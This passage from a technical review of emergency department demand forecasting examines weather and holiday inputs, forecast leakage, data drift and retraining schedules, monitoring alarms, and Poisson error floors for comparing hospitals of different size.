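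The Tampere model includes both month and temperature, and their effects largely offset each other between January and August. The January coefficient is 34.5 patients higher than the August coefficient, but the model also adds 0.45 patients for each degree in the day's minimum temperature and 0.89 for each degree in the maximum. If August is about 20 degrees warmer than January, the temperature terms add about 27 patients to the August forecast. The month and temperature coefficients therefore can't be interpreted separately. In a January 10 degrees warmer than normal, the model would forecast about 13 extra arrivals, although its training data include few such Januaries.

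The effects of weather can also be delayed. Ice causes falls on the same day, whereas cold weather may lead to more respiratory illness over the following days or weeks. A distributed lag model allows for this by adding up the effects of today's temperature and earlier ones:

$$\text{temperature effect on day }t=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}f_\ell(T_{t-\ell})$$

where $T_{t-\ell}$ is the temperature $\ell$ days earlier, $L$ is the longest delay considered, and each $f_\ell$ can be a curve, so that both heat and cold can raise demand.

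*Forecasting tool of hospital demand during heat periods* (2026) uses a model that includes temperature to forecast emergency visits at a major hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Visits were lowest at about 15°C and at least 3% higher above 20°C. In warm periods, the model's forecasts one to three weeks ahead were more accurate than those of a model without temperature. At a department with 200 arrivals a day, 3% is 6 patients, so heat may be worth including even if it barely changes the average error over a year.

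Delayed weather effects are easier to use in forecasting than immediate ones. If cold weather raises demand ten days later, a forecast for next week can use temperatures already on record, whereas the hospital would need a weather forecast to account for an immediate effect.

### Observed weather and forecast weather

Using the weather recorded on the target day is leakage, though analysts often do it because the data are easy to download. Tuominen and colleagues acknowledge using recorded weather because they had no archived forecasts, and they assumed that weather is predictable enough one day ahead.

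The model's two temperature terms together add 1.34 patients for each degree, and its remaining errors have a standard deviation of about 18.8 patients. If temperatures typically differ from the seasonal normal by 5 degrees, and the model treats the weather forecast as exact, the temperature terms would typically shift its prediction by about 6.7 patients.

| Temperature input | Approximate RMSE (patients) |
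|---|---|
| Recorded temperature | 18.8 |
| Forecast with a typical error of 2 degrees | 19.0 |
| Forecast with a typical error of 4 degrees | 19.5 |
| Seasonal normal only | 19.9 |

Most of the benefit remains when the temperature forecast is off by 2 degrees, which is plausible for the next day, but about two-thirds of it is gone at 4 degrees. Using recorded temperatures is therefore a small flaw in a test one day ahead but a serious flaw at one or two weeks. The flaw is probably larger for snow and storms, which are harder to predict and can change demand more suddenly. If the Bern test used recorded temperatures, its gains at one to three weeks are also larger than the hospital would get in live use.

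The remedy is to fit and test the model on archived weather forecasts issued as far ahead as the arrivals forecast. For example, a forecast of arrivals seven days ahead needs the weather forecast issued seven days ahead. Fitting the model on these forecasts, as well as testing it on them, can help it learn to give less weight to unreliable weather predictions.

Crisafulli and colleagues did this for forecasts one day ahead. They took the Spanish weather agency's forecast from the day before each target date and used a language model to turn its wording on rain and wind into scores from 0 to 4. Their accuracy measure, SMAPE, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual count. Adding weather to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, changed the error as follows:

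| Shift | SMAPE without weather | SMAPE with weather |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 9.03% | 9.21% |
| Afternoon | 10.29% | 10.02% |
| Night | 12.08% | 11.73% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that Mallorca's weather is so mild and regular that the calendar already serves as a proxy for it.

### What outside inputs have added

*Forecasting Daily Volume and Acuity of Patients in the Emergency Department* (2016) noted that published findings conflict on whether weather data improves forecasts. The findings still conflict, partly because researchers add weather along with many other inputs and compare the results with different baseline models.

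Tuominen and colleagues collected 158 inputs for Tampere, including weather, holidays, free beds in nearby hospitals, visits to the hospital's website, Google searches and individual public events. They fitted their models on data from June 2015 to December 2017, then made one-day-ahead forecasts until June 2019. ARIMA, using past arrivals alone, had a MAPE of 7.1%. Adding a small set of calendar and weather inputs reduced it to 6.6%, but adding all 158 raised it to 8.4%, slightly worse than repeating last week's count (8.2%).

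The error fell from 7.1% to 6.6%, an improvement of about 1.3 patients a day. This was not significant in the researchers' test, but the test compared average errors without pairing them by day, so it could easily miss a real difference. The improvement also cannot be attributed to weather alone, because the same step added weekdays, months and holidays.

The team then tried two automatic methods for choosing among the 158 inputs. Each gave a MAPE of 6.9% when combined with a model that updates its coefficients every day, compared with 7.0% for the best model using past arrivals alone. One method kept 62 inputs, including 30 individual public events, and its only weather input was snow depth. The other kept 55, including 29 events, and its only weather input was cloud cover.

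An annual event occurs only two or three times in the fitting period, so these selections are weak evidence that a particular concert or sports match sends people to hospital. The researchers warn that some events may have been selected only because there were so many to choose from. They add that most events take place at weekends, so an event's apparent effect may be a weekend effect.

A second retrospective study from Tampere, *Forecasting emergency department occupancy with advanced machine learning models and multivariable input*, forecast occupancy over the next 24 hours. The researchers tested each model on 365 days, both with past occupancy alone and with 167 inputs, including traffic counts, free beds and the next day's recorded weather.

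| Model | MAE with past occupancy only | MAE with 167 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 6.66 | 6.63 |
| TFT (a neural network) | 7.18 | 6.86 |
| DeepAR (a neural network) | 8.56 | 7.10 |

All the extra data reduced the best model's error by 0.03 patients. The two neural networks improved more, but this does not show that traffic or weather was useful, because the 167 inputs also include the hour and weekday, which the simpler versions had to infer from past occupancy. Even with every input, both networks were less accurate than LightGBM using past occupancy alone. A hospital would do better to try a stronger model before paying to connect dozens of data sources.

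This study also shows why ranking inputs cannot replace comparing errors. The researchers used SHAP, which divides each forecast into contributions from its inputs. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, 18 of LightGBM's 20 most important inputs were traffic counts, yet removing all the outside inputs, including traffic, made almost no difference to the error. Traffic follows the same daily and weekly cycle as the hospital, so the model can learn that cycle from either traffic or the hospital's own history. *Forecasting and Explaining Emergency Department Visits in a Public Hospital* ranks the day's maximum temperature among the top three inputs at a hospital in Ioannina, Greece. This may reflect a real effect of heat, or the model may be using temperature to tell summer from winter.

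Studies in the United States have reached different results. Hu, Cato and colleagues (2024) found in *Use of Real-Time Information to Predict Future Arrivals in the Emergency Department* that real-time inputs improved accuracy by 5% to 11% in New York. The useful inputs included weather, Google searches and recent arrival counts, so weather accounts for only part of the gain. In Detroit, Etu, Monplaisir and colleagues (2022) added archived weather and the timing of the COVID-19 lockdown to several models in *A Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Forecasting Models*. For short-term forecasts, none of these models beat Holt–Winters, a form of exponential smoothing that uses only past arrivals. Their data cover one normal spring, in 2019, and one under lockdown, in 2020, which is a poor basis for learning how spring weather affects demand.

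In *Deep learning modelling to forecast emergency department visits*, Ming, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined calendar and weather data with internet searches and a stock market price. An input can help predict hospital visits without causing them. Searches for symptoms, for example, could rise before arrivals do. A stock price needs stronger evidence of predictive value, because share prices and hospital arrivals can both drift upwards for years, and any two drifting series may appear related until one changes direction.

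Search data can also leak future information. Google Trends scales its figures so that the highest value in the requested period is 100. If an analyst downloads five years at once and the highest value falls in the last year, that value sets the scale for the four earlier years.

### Checking a suspected pattern

The simplest check is to remove an input, refit the model and run the same backtest again. Inputs that contain the same information should be removed together, because an analyst who removes them one at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them matters. In the Madinah study, removing the 10 inputs for the time and date left the MAE at 3.75, because past counts from the same hours on earlier days contain much of the same daily and weekly pattern. Removing the structured past counts raised the MAE to 4.71.

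For holidays, the analyst should also score the affected days separately, using a list of dates fixed before the test. Suppose a three-year test contains 33 such days, and adding holiday indicators reduces the forecast error on those days by an average of 5 patients, with a standard deviation of 12. The 95% interval for the average reduction is about 5 ± 4.1, which just excludes zero. Suppose also that refitting the model with the indicators shifts the errors on ordinary days by about 2 patients in either direction. If the analyst compares the forecasts with and without the indicators over all 1,092 days, the average reduction is 0.15 ± 0.17, which does not exclude zero. The separate score can detect the benefit because it leaves out the noise from more than a thousand ordinary days.

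### Shrinking rare effects

Instead of choosing between a full holiday effect and none, the analyst can shrink the estimate towards a common value, such as the average effect of all public holidays:

$$\hat\beta=w\,\bar x+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average effect observed for this holiday, $m$ is the common value and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across holidays. Suppose public holidays lower arrivals by 10 patients on average, $\tau$ is 8, and Christmas appears to lower them by 30. With five Christmases and $\sigma=12.6$, $w$ is 0.67 and the shrunk estimate is a drop of 23 patients. With one Christmas, $w$ is 0.29 and the estimate is a drop of 16 patients.

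The elastic net also shrinks effects, but towards zero. That makes sense for 13 March, when there is no reason to expect unusual demand. For a public holiday that closes most doctors' surgeries, it is better to shrink the effect towards the average for similar holidays.

The common value can also come from other hospitals. Suppose Westbrook has recorded only one Christmas, when arrivals were 5 below normal, while ten similar hospitals nearby averaged a drop of 28. If the true effect varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 patients, the formula gives Westbrook a drop of about 25. The analyst should use percentages if the hospitals differ in size. Results from ten hospitals in the same year are not independent, because one influenza outbreak or snowstorm can affect them all.

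### Fake holidays and borrowed weather

A placebo test replaces a real input with a fake one that has no reason to help. For Eastbrook's holidays, the analyst could:

1. Match each holiday with a random ordinary date in the same season and on the same weekday, and mark that date as a holiday instead.
2. Refit the model, run the same backtest and record how much the fake indicators reduce the error on the fake holidays.
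3. Repeat this 200 times with different dates.
4. Compare the benefit of the real indicators with those 200 results.

If 40 of the 200 fake sets do at least as well as the real one, the holiday effect could easily be chance.

The analyst can replace the temperatures with those from the same dates in another year. This keeps the normal seasonal pattern but removes the actual weather. If the forecasts are just as accurate, the model was using temperature as a proxy for the time of year.

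Shuffling the days at random would be a poor test for temperature or a stock price, because it also destroys the seasonal pattern or the long-term drift. The real series might predict demand better than the shuffled one just because it changes slowly. For the stock price, the analyst could shift the whole series by a year or substitute the price of an unrelated company.

None of these checks can replace data from another Christmas. The analyst can write down the expected effect before the next Christmas and compare it with what happens, but that will also be a single noisy observation. With five past Christmases and a typical error of 12.6 patients, the count could miss the forecast by 27 patients in either direction without giving strong reason to doubt the estimate.

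### Patterns that should change elsewhere

A pattern can pass every check at one hospital and still be wrong for another. Rostami-Tabar and Ziel cite four studies in which public holidays increased emergency visits and five in which holidays reduced them. They found that visits fell at Christmas in the British hospital they studied, but the title of an Australian paper in their reference list describes emergency departments as "busiest over the Christmas holiday period". Such differences may depend on which other services close, who leaves town and whether Christmas falls in winter or summer.

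Some changes are predictable before anyone tests the model at a new hospital:

| Pattern in the original model | Where to expect a change |
|---|---|
| Saturday and Sunday form the weekend | Saudi Arabia, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday |
| Holidays fall on or near the same civil date each year | Places that observe Islamic holidays, which move through the seasons |
| Snow and ice increase injuries | Tropical cities |
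| Arrivals rise above 20°C | Hot regions, where 20°C is a cool day |
| Visitors increase demand in summer | Cities that residents leave in summer, or where visitors come for a pilgrimage |

Climate can change an input's effect or make the input useless. A temperature effect learned in Tampere would add little to forecasts in Singapore, where Guo and colleagues made theirs, because every month there is hot. Two departments in the same hospital may also need different inputs. Antczak and colleagues cite research that supports analyzing outside inputs separately for each department.

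Tourism in Mallorca is a milder case. The island's population roughly doubles in summer, yet when Crisafulli and colleagues added tourist numbers to their forecasts, accuracy changed by fewer than two patients per shift. That small gain may be slightly overstated, because their estimate for a given day could use the tourist total for that whole month, which nobody would have had at the time. They explain that the gain is small because tourism follows the seasons so closely that the calendar already captures most of it. A model that relies on the calendar in this way has in effect learned Mallorca's tourist season, and its summer forecasts would probably be too high in a city without one.

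Refitting the model at the new hospital re-estimates the effect of each listed holiday but does not correct the list. An analyst who reruns a British procedure in Madinah with the British calendar will get an estimated effect for 25 December, an ordinary working day there, and none for Eid. The description of a method therefore needs to specify which inputs each hospital must replace, including its weekend, holidays, school terms and source of weather forecasts.

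## When the hospital itself changes

A pattern can also stop holding at the hospital where the analyst found it. Good results on past years are therefore evidence about next year only if the relevant conditions last.

What must stay the same depends on the forecaster. One that uses only the calendar relies on a steady general level of demand, whereas the same-weekday baseline adjusts to a new level within a week or so. A bed forecast also depends on doctors continuing to admit the same sorts of patients.

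### What can change

Suppose a walk-in clinic near Eastbrook closes and 20 more people a day come to the emergency department. A calendar-only model will forecast 20 too few arrivals a day until the analyst refits it.

The mix of patients can change while the total stays at 200 a day. Suppose Eastbrook admits 15% of patients under 75 and 50% of older ones. With 40 older patients a day, it admits 44 people. If a new retirement village raises that number to 60 and the number of younger patients falls to 140, it admits 51. The arrivals forecast is still right, but a bed forecast that assumes 22% of arrivals need admission is now 7 beds too low. A forecast that uses each patient's age would adjust for the change.

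A new admission rule changes the relation between the model's inputs and demand. If doctors start sending home low-risk patients with chest pain whom they used to keep overnight, the same 200 patients need fewer beds. Their ages and symptoms are no longer enough to predict demand accurately, because the model was fitted to admissions under the old rule.

A new records system can change the arrival count even if the same patients come. If the old system counted people when a nurse assessed them and the new one counts them at the front desk, the count will now include people who leave before being assessed.

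Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, give formal definitions of two kinds of drift. With inputs $x$, outcome $y$ and two dates $t$ and $t'$,

$$\text{data drift: }P_t(x)\neq P_{t'}(x),\qquad \text{concept drift: }P_t(y\mid x)\neq P_{t'}(y\mid x).$$

The retirement village causes data drift and the admission rule causes concept drift. Other researchers use the terms differently. *Forecasting patient flows with pandemic induced concept drift using explainable machine learning* (Susnjak and Maddigan, 2023) applies "concept drift" to disruptions in the usual pattern of arrivals.

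Real events often combine several changes. At Southampton General Hospital, Duckworth and colleagues found that the start of the pandemic brought fewer and older patients, a higher admission rate, and a larger share of visits with recorded vital signs. The last change could mean that patients were sicker, that staff had changed how they kept records, or both.

### Forecast errors before, during and after the pandemic

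*The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* follows four departments in one American region from March 2018 to April 2023. Three treat adults and one treats children, and together they had about 250,000 visits a year before the pandemic. The study forecast each department's monthly total with four versions of exponential smoothing. The average MAPEs for all four departments, given earlier, hide a large difference between the adult and children's departments:

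| Departments | 23 months before COVID-19 | 25 months during it | 14 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.88% | 15.21% | 6.45% |
| Three adult departments | 3.03% | 11.89% | 4.48% |
| Children's department | 6.42% | 25.18% | 12.34% |

Accuracy improved after the pandemic but did not return to its earlier level. The error was still about 50% higher than before the pandemic for the adult departments, and nearly double for the children's department. The slow recovery is unsurprising, since a model using the previous 24 months to forecast March 2022 was trained only on pandemic months.

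The comparison may exaggerate how much forecast errors grew during the pandemic. Three of the four methods use 24 months of history, but the study's data begin only 23 months before its pandemic period. Unless the study used older records, some of its pre-pandemic errors must measure how closely the models fitted months already in their data, which is easier than forecasting new ones. The percentage errors are also for monthly totals, in which much of the daily variation cancels out, so they are not comparable with the daily errors in other studies.

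The ranking of the methods changed too. An analyst choosing the most accurate method for the adult departments in January 2020 would have picked a seasonal method built into Excel, which had the lowest error before the pandemic (2.18%) but the highest over the next two years (16.69%). The error of a version of Holt–Winters using 12 months of history rose less, from 2.36% to 8.92%. The paper's text describes Holt–Winters as the most accurate method before the pandemic, but its table shows a lower error for the Excel method.

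Crisafulli and colleagues tested a random forest across the same break without refitting it. They trained it on Palma de Mallorca's records up to February 2018 and used it to forecast 2022. Between the year before the pandemic and 2022, the error (SMAPE) of the version without weather data rose from 9.0% to 14.9% for the morning shift, from 10.3% to 15.8% for the afternoon and from 12.1% to 15.3% for the night.

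The researchers attribute the decline to changes brought by the pandemic, but ordinary growth may also have contributed. Arrivals in Palma had been rising for years, and a random forest averages counts from its training data, so it cannot forecast a number higher than any in those data. This model also used no recent counts that could have revealed a new level of demand. The researchers considered their single year of post-pandemic data too little for refitting.

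### Testing how a forecaster adapts

An analyst can use past breaks to test adaptation, provided that the real counts are still in the data. Antczak and colleagues replaced the pandemic counts with synthetic ones, so their backtest cannot show how their models would have coped. For a break in Eastbrook's records, the analyst could:

1. Find the date of the change from hospital documents, without looking at the forecast errors.
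2. Run the usual rolling-origin evaluation through that date, with several lengths of training window.
3. Score the first 4 weeks after the break, weeks 5 to 12 and weeks 13 to 26 separately, for both the model and the baseline.
4. Measure the recovery time, for example the number of weeks until the four-week MAE returns to within 10% of its level in the year before and stays there for two months.

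Susnjak and Maddigan's study of two urgent-care clinics in Auckland comes close to this design. They refitted their models for each of 286 test weeks between January 2017 and July 2022, using up to five years of earlier data, and forecast daily arrivals seven days ahead. Their best model combined the forecasts of several others. They compared it with the clinics' own rule, which added 5% to the count from a year earlier, and with a weighted average of the counts from one week, two weeks, and one, two and three years earlier. At the larger clinic, the MAPEs were:

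| Test year | Combined model | Last year's count plus 5% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.5% | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| 2020 | 11.6% | 29.9% | 14.9% |
| 2021 | 8.9% | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 2022 (to July) | 9.7% | 14.8% | 9.7% |

The same disruption made the clinics' rule inaccurate in two years. In 2020 the rule used normal counts from 2019, and in 2021 it used the disrupted counts from 2020. The weighted average did much better because it gave the most weight to the latest two weeks, and by 2022 it was as accurate as the combined model.

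The combined model also used outside information, including internet searches, pedestrian counts and New Zealand's COVID-19 alert level. Without these inputs, its error would have been 13.7% in 2020 and 10.3% in 2021, but slightly lower in 2022, at 9.2%. The alert level could not have helped much at the first lockdown, because there were no earlier data on how a lockdown affected arrivals. The gain is realistic only if each forecast used the alert level known seven days in advance.

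Yearly averages can hide a quick recovery. *Daily surgery caseload prediction* reports a monthly MAPE of 12%, 9%, 21%, 59%, 17% and 10% for January to June 2020. The lockdown began in late March and continued through April, when the error peaked, and by June the error was almost back to normal. The model was based on a fixed extract of past data, so the error probably fell because surgery resumed rather than because the model adapted. An analyst can distinguish these explanations by running a frozen copy of the model alongside a refitted one. If both models' errors fall equally fast, the hospital has probably returned to its old pattern.

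### Short and long training windows

A simple model shows how the training window affects adaptation. Suppose Eastbrook forecasts each day as the average for that weekday over the last $W$ weeks, and demand then rises permanently by 20 patients a day. After $k$ weeks, with $k$ no larger than $W$, the forecasts are too low by

$$20\left(1-\frac{k}{W}\right).$$

With an expanding window that already holds 156 weeks of data, the shortfall is $20\times156/(156+k)$.

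| Weeks since the change | 8-week window | 52-week window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| 26 | 0 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| 52 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 |

The short window is less accurate when nothing changes. If daily counts vary independently around their weekday average with a standard deviation of 15, a window of $W$ weeks has an RMSE of $15\sqrt{1+1/W}$, which is 15.9 patients with 8 weeks and 15.1 with 52. Eight weeks after the change, the 52-week window's RMSE would be about 22.7, compared with 15.9 for the 8-week window. In this example, the accuracy the short window gains after a change is much larger than what it loses in stable periods.

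This simple model leaves out the other drawback of a short window, which is that it contains few or no winters and holidays. The 365-day window that Huang and colleagues used always covers a full year, but by late March 2021 it contained only pandemic days. Their forecasts for early 2022 also depended on data from the previous winter, when influenza was very rare. They tested only one window length, so they could not tell whether two or three years would have worked better.

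In *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning*, Kuan (2026) deliberately used a short history, 91 weeks of data from after the pandemic, to forecast Taiwan's weekly hospital admissions for enterovirus, a common childhood infection. The mean absolute error was 4.7 admissions in the training data and 17.6 in the test data. Some gap is normal for a random forest, which can fit its training data almost exactly, and the test lasted only 11 weeks. But the training data included just two of the usual spring and summer peaks, too few to show much about how such peaks vary.

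The analyst can estimate the current level of demand from the last few weeks, and the seasonal and holiday effects from several years. Alternatively, if someone has noticed the change and knows its date, the analyst can keep the whole history and add an input that is 0 before the clinic closed and 1 afterwards. Four weeks after the closure, the model would have 28 days from which to estimate the effect, with a standard error of about 2.8 patients if the days are independent.

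### Drift in predictions for individual patients

The most detailed evidence on refitting comes from models that estimate each patient's chance of admission rather than how many people will arrive. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, fitted XGBoost to 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then replayed the 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, adding up the patients' estimated chances to predict each day's admissions.

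The average daily bed error was 7.42 beds without retraining, 4.02 with half-yearly retraining and 4.48 with quarterly retraining. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The difference between the two schedules was not statistically significant. The model's error on its training data was only 0.04 beds, which is implausibly small for a typical day at a hospital with about 60 admissions a day, so errors in opposite directions probably cancel in this measure. If so, these figures show how far the forecasts were too high or too low on average over each quarter, and the typical error on a single day was larger.

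AUROC, the usual accuracy measure for such models, did not show the problem. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to a randomly chosen patient who was not. For the model without retraining, AUROC averaged 0.875 over the six years, higher than the 0.860 on the training data. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every patient's predicted chance of admission is 4 percentage points too low, the ranking stays the same, but the predicted total for 200 patients is 8 beds too low.

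Even the retrained models' bed forecasts became less accurate over time. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so the latest changes had little weight, as in the expanding window above.

A companion study at Perth Children's Hospital compared more schedules. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of visits up to June 2024:

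| Retraining | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Never | 7.69 |

Without retraining, the model's error grew from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, mostly because it predicted too few admissions after 2022. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly, and it needed a quarter of the computing. These errors look too small for single days, because with about 187 patients a day, chance alone should produce a typical miss of 3 or 4 beds. The figures may describe weekly averages, which would not affect the ranking of the retraining schedules.

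Frequent retraining did not remove the errors caused by sudden swings in demand. The weekly model did worst in the quarters when daily attendance varied most. A monthly schedule does not necessarily suit a forecaster of arrivals either, since the refitting interval made almost no difference at the two London hospitals that Vollmer and colleagues studied.

### Monitoring and refitting

Once a forecaster is in use, the analyst can keep scoring it as in the backtest, computing the MAE over the last 28 days each week for both the model and the baseline. If both errors rise, demand may have become harder to predict, as in an outbreak. If only the model's error rises, the model is probably out of date. After the clinic near Eastbrook closes, for example, the baseline's error soon returns to about 16 patients, while a calendar-only model's would rise from 12 to about 21.

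The analyst can also use the backtest to set the alarm limit. If the running MAE exceeded the limit in one week out of 50 during stable periods, a weekly check will give about one false alarm a year. Each department needs its own limit. The study of four American departments defined an acceptable MAPE as 5.8% or less for all of them, but the children's department had averaged 6.42% before the pandemic. An alarm limit of 5.8% would have triggered repeated alarms there in normal times.

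A running MAE is slow to reveal a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, is more sensitive. With $e_t$ as the actual count minus the forecast, the analyst calculates

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+e_t-a)$$

each day and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $a$ stops small random errors from building up. Suppose daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 15, and the analyst chooses $a=5$ and $h=75$. A lasting rise of 20 patients would trigger an alarm after about six days on average, and a rise of 10 after about two weeks. False alarms would come about every eight months. They would be more frequent if errors on neighbouring days were correlated, so the analyst should check the limit on the backtest's errors. A second sum with the signs reversed detects a fall in demand.

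It also helps to monitor the inputs. In March 2020, the patients arriving in Southampton had already changed while the admission model's AUROC was still within its normal range. Williams and colleagues used the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each category at two times:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i(p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the old share in category $i$ and $p_i$ is the new one. Values from 0.1 to 0.25 were treated as moderate drift and higher values as substantial drift.

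These limits are a poor guide to the effect on bed demand. When Eastbrook's share of older patients rises from 20% to 30%, the index is only 0.05, although the hospital needs 7 more beds a day. At the general hospital in Perth, the index for patients' main complaints was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, including quarters in 2018 when the model that wasn't retrained was still about as accurate as the others.

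For refitting, the simplest rule is a fixed schedule. Williams and colleagues suggest that future research test retraining whenever the bed error crosses a preset limit, perhaps with monthly retraining as a minimum. A hospital can also plan a refit around a change it knows about, such as a new admission rule. When an alarm goes off, the analyst could:

1. Check the data first, because refitting to faulty counts would build the fault into the model.
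2. Ask staff what changed, and whether it is likely to last.
3. Refit the model without the latest two weeks, and compare its forecasts for those weeks with the current model's.
4. Switch if the refitted model is clearly better, and keep the old one running for comparison.

If a new records system caused the alarm, running both systems side by side for a few weeks would show how to convert the old counts to the new definition. If staff have begun acting on the forecasts, their actions may also have changed the errors.

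The analyst should backtest the whole monitoring rule, including its false alarms and the time it takes to respond. Otherwise the backtest measures a forecaster refitted on a different schedule from the one the hospital uses.

### How often new breaks will come

Past breaks show how a method handled those changes. A window that helped the forecaster recover quickly after a lockdown may do badly when the number of older patients rises slowly. And if the analyst chose the window because it did best after one break, its recovery time for that break will look better than it should.

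The records provide even less information about how often breaks occur. If Eastbrook's five years contain two breaks, and breaks happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about one every 20 years to three every two years. The hospital's plans are often a better guide to next year, since managers may already know that a clinic will close in June or that a new records system will start in September.

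## Comparing forecast errors between hospitals of different size

An analyst can judge a rise in a forecaster's error against the same hospital's past errors. Comparing errors between hospitals is harder because hospital size affects them.

Eastbrook's model misses by an average of 12 patients a day, or 6% of its 200 average daily arrivals. If managers at Westbrook, which averages 90 arrivals a day, set the same 6% target, their forecaster would need an MAE of 5.4 patients. But if patients arrive independently, even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 7.6 patients a day on average at Westbrook, or 8.4%.

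Chance variation is proportionally larger in small counts. MAPE divides each error by the count, which removes the units but does not correct for this variation. Researchers often overlook this limitation. Huang and colleagues write that MAPE allows comparison between departments of different sizes, and Porto and Fogliatto (2024), in *Enhanced forecasting of emergency department patient arrivals using feature engineering approach*, call it scale-independent.

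### The Poisson error floor

Suppose 300,000 people live near Eastbrook, and each has a 1 in 1,500 chance of coming to the emergency department on a given day. The expected number of arrivals, $\lambda$, is 200. The smallest achievable error follows in five steps:

1. One person adds either 0 or 1 to the count. If the chance of coming is $p$, the variance of that person's contribution is $p(1-p)$, which is almost exactly $p$ when $p$ is small.
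2. If people come independently, their variances add up, so the variance of the total is about $\lambda$. A count of this kind follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.
3. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt\lambda$, or 14.1 patients at Eastbrook.
4. For means above about 20, the distribution is close to a bell curve, whose average distance from the centre is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations.
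5. A perfect forecaster knows $\lambda$ for each day but not who will fall ill, so the best possible forecast is $\lambda$ itself.

This gives

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{floor}}\approx0.8\sqrt\lambda,\qquad \text{percentage floor}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

A hospital four times as large has twice the MAE floor and half the percentage floor:

| Average arrivals a day | MAE floor (patients) | Percentage floor |
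|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 16.0% |
| 50 | 5.6 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.0% |
| 200 | 11.3 | 5.6% |
| 400 | 16.0 | 4.0% |

The derivation assumes independent arrivals and a known mean. People's chances of coming can differ, as long as each chance is small.

Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, show that differences in sales volume can make equally good forecasts look unequal. They took real sales data from shops and constructed artificial forecasts that were equally good for every department, with sales varying around them as a Poisson distribution would. The forecasts for one food department looked worse than those for one hobby department when measured by MAE (0.90 items against 0.24), but better when the errors were measured as a share of sales (37% against 77%).

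### Emergency departments compared with their floors

Vollmer and colleagues report headline errors for one-day-ahead forecasts at their two London hospitals. The table compares these errors with the floor and adds the SARIMA result from Huang and colleagues.

| Department | Arrivals a day | MAE | MAE floor | MAE ÷ floor | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Mary's | 208 | 14 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 6.8% |
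| Charing Cross | 106 | 10 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 8.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | 85 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 13.8% |

The MAPE of the Charing Cross forecasts is about a quarter higher than that of the St Mary's forecasts, but the two sets are about equally good relative to the floor.

These ratios are approximate. The headline MAE of 10 at Charing Cross is rounded down from about 10.6, which alone would give a ratio of 1.3. Attendances there were also rising, and dividing the MAE by the MAPE suggests they averaged about 123 a day during the test. That raises the floor to about 8.8 and brings the ratio back to 1.2.

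The forecast horizons also differ. Huang and colleagues average their errors over forecasts one to seven days ahead. One version of the linear model at St Mary's had an MAE of 15.13 at seven days ahead, also about 1.3 times the floor. Huang and colleagues' test also includes the pandemic, while the London data end in 2018. Their MAE of 9.6 is 11.3% of 85 daily arrivals, well below their MAPE of 13.8%, so either some very quiet days had large percentage errors or the department averaged fewer than 85 arrivals a day during the test. If it averaged 75, their MAE would be 1.4 times the floor.

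Huang and colleagues were puzzled that their LSTM had a MAPE of 17.27% when Ming and colleagues reported 4.87% for theirs. Some of this gap is probably due to hospital size. With 85 Poisson arrivals a day, no model could get below about 8.7%, and this floor falls to 4.87% only at about 270 arrivals a day.

A forecast with a higher percentage error can even be the better one. The Australian hospital studied by Antczak and colleagues had about 54 arrivals a day. Their best MAE, 6.63, was 12% of that, nearly twice the percentage error at St Mary's, but only 1.13 times the floor. Some of this advantage may come from using generated counts for the pandemic, if the test included any of those days.

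Porto and Fogliatto tested six algorithms at 11 departments in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands, with average daily arrivals ranging from 36 to 268. The best models' MAPEs ranged from 5.03% to 14.1%. The MAPE floors for the largest and smallest departments are 4.9% and 13.3%, so size alone could account for almost the whole range.

### Months, days and hours

The same effect appears within one hospital when the forecasts cover shorter periods. Boyle, Jessup and colleagues, in *Predicting emergency department admissions*, forecast how many emergency patients would be admitted at hospitals in Queensland. Boyle (2009), describing the same project, gives an average of 50 admissions a day for one hospital, which is enough to calculate the floors:

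| Period | Expected admissions | Percentage floor | Published MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1,520 | 2% | 2% |
| Day | 50 | 11% | 11% |
| Four hours | 8.3 | 28% | 38% |
| Hour | 2.1 | 55% | 50% |

The error rises from 2% to 50% mainly because the counts get smaller, so the increase is not good evidence that the method works for months and fails for hours.

The hourly error appears to be below the floor, but the formula is unreliable for such small counts. With an average of 2.1 admissions an hour, about one hour in eight has none, and MAPE is undefined for those hours. If the analyst drops them, exact Poisson probabilities give a MAPE of about 47% for a forecast of 2 every hour. A forecast of 1 every hour has a lower MAPE, 44%, although it is far too low on average. Choosing a model by its hourly MAPE could therefore leave the hospital short of beds.

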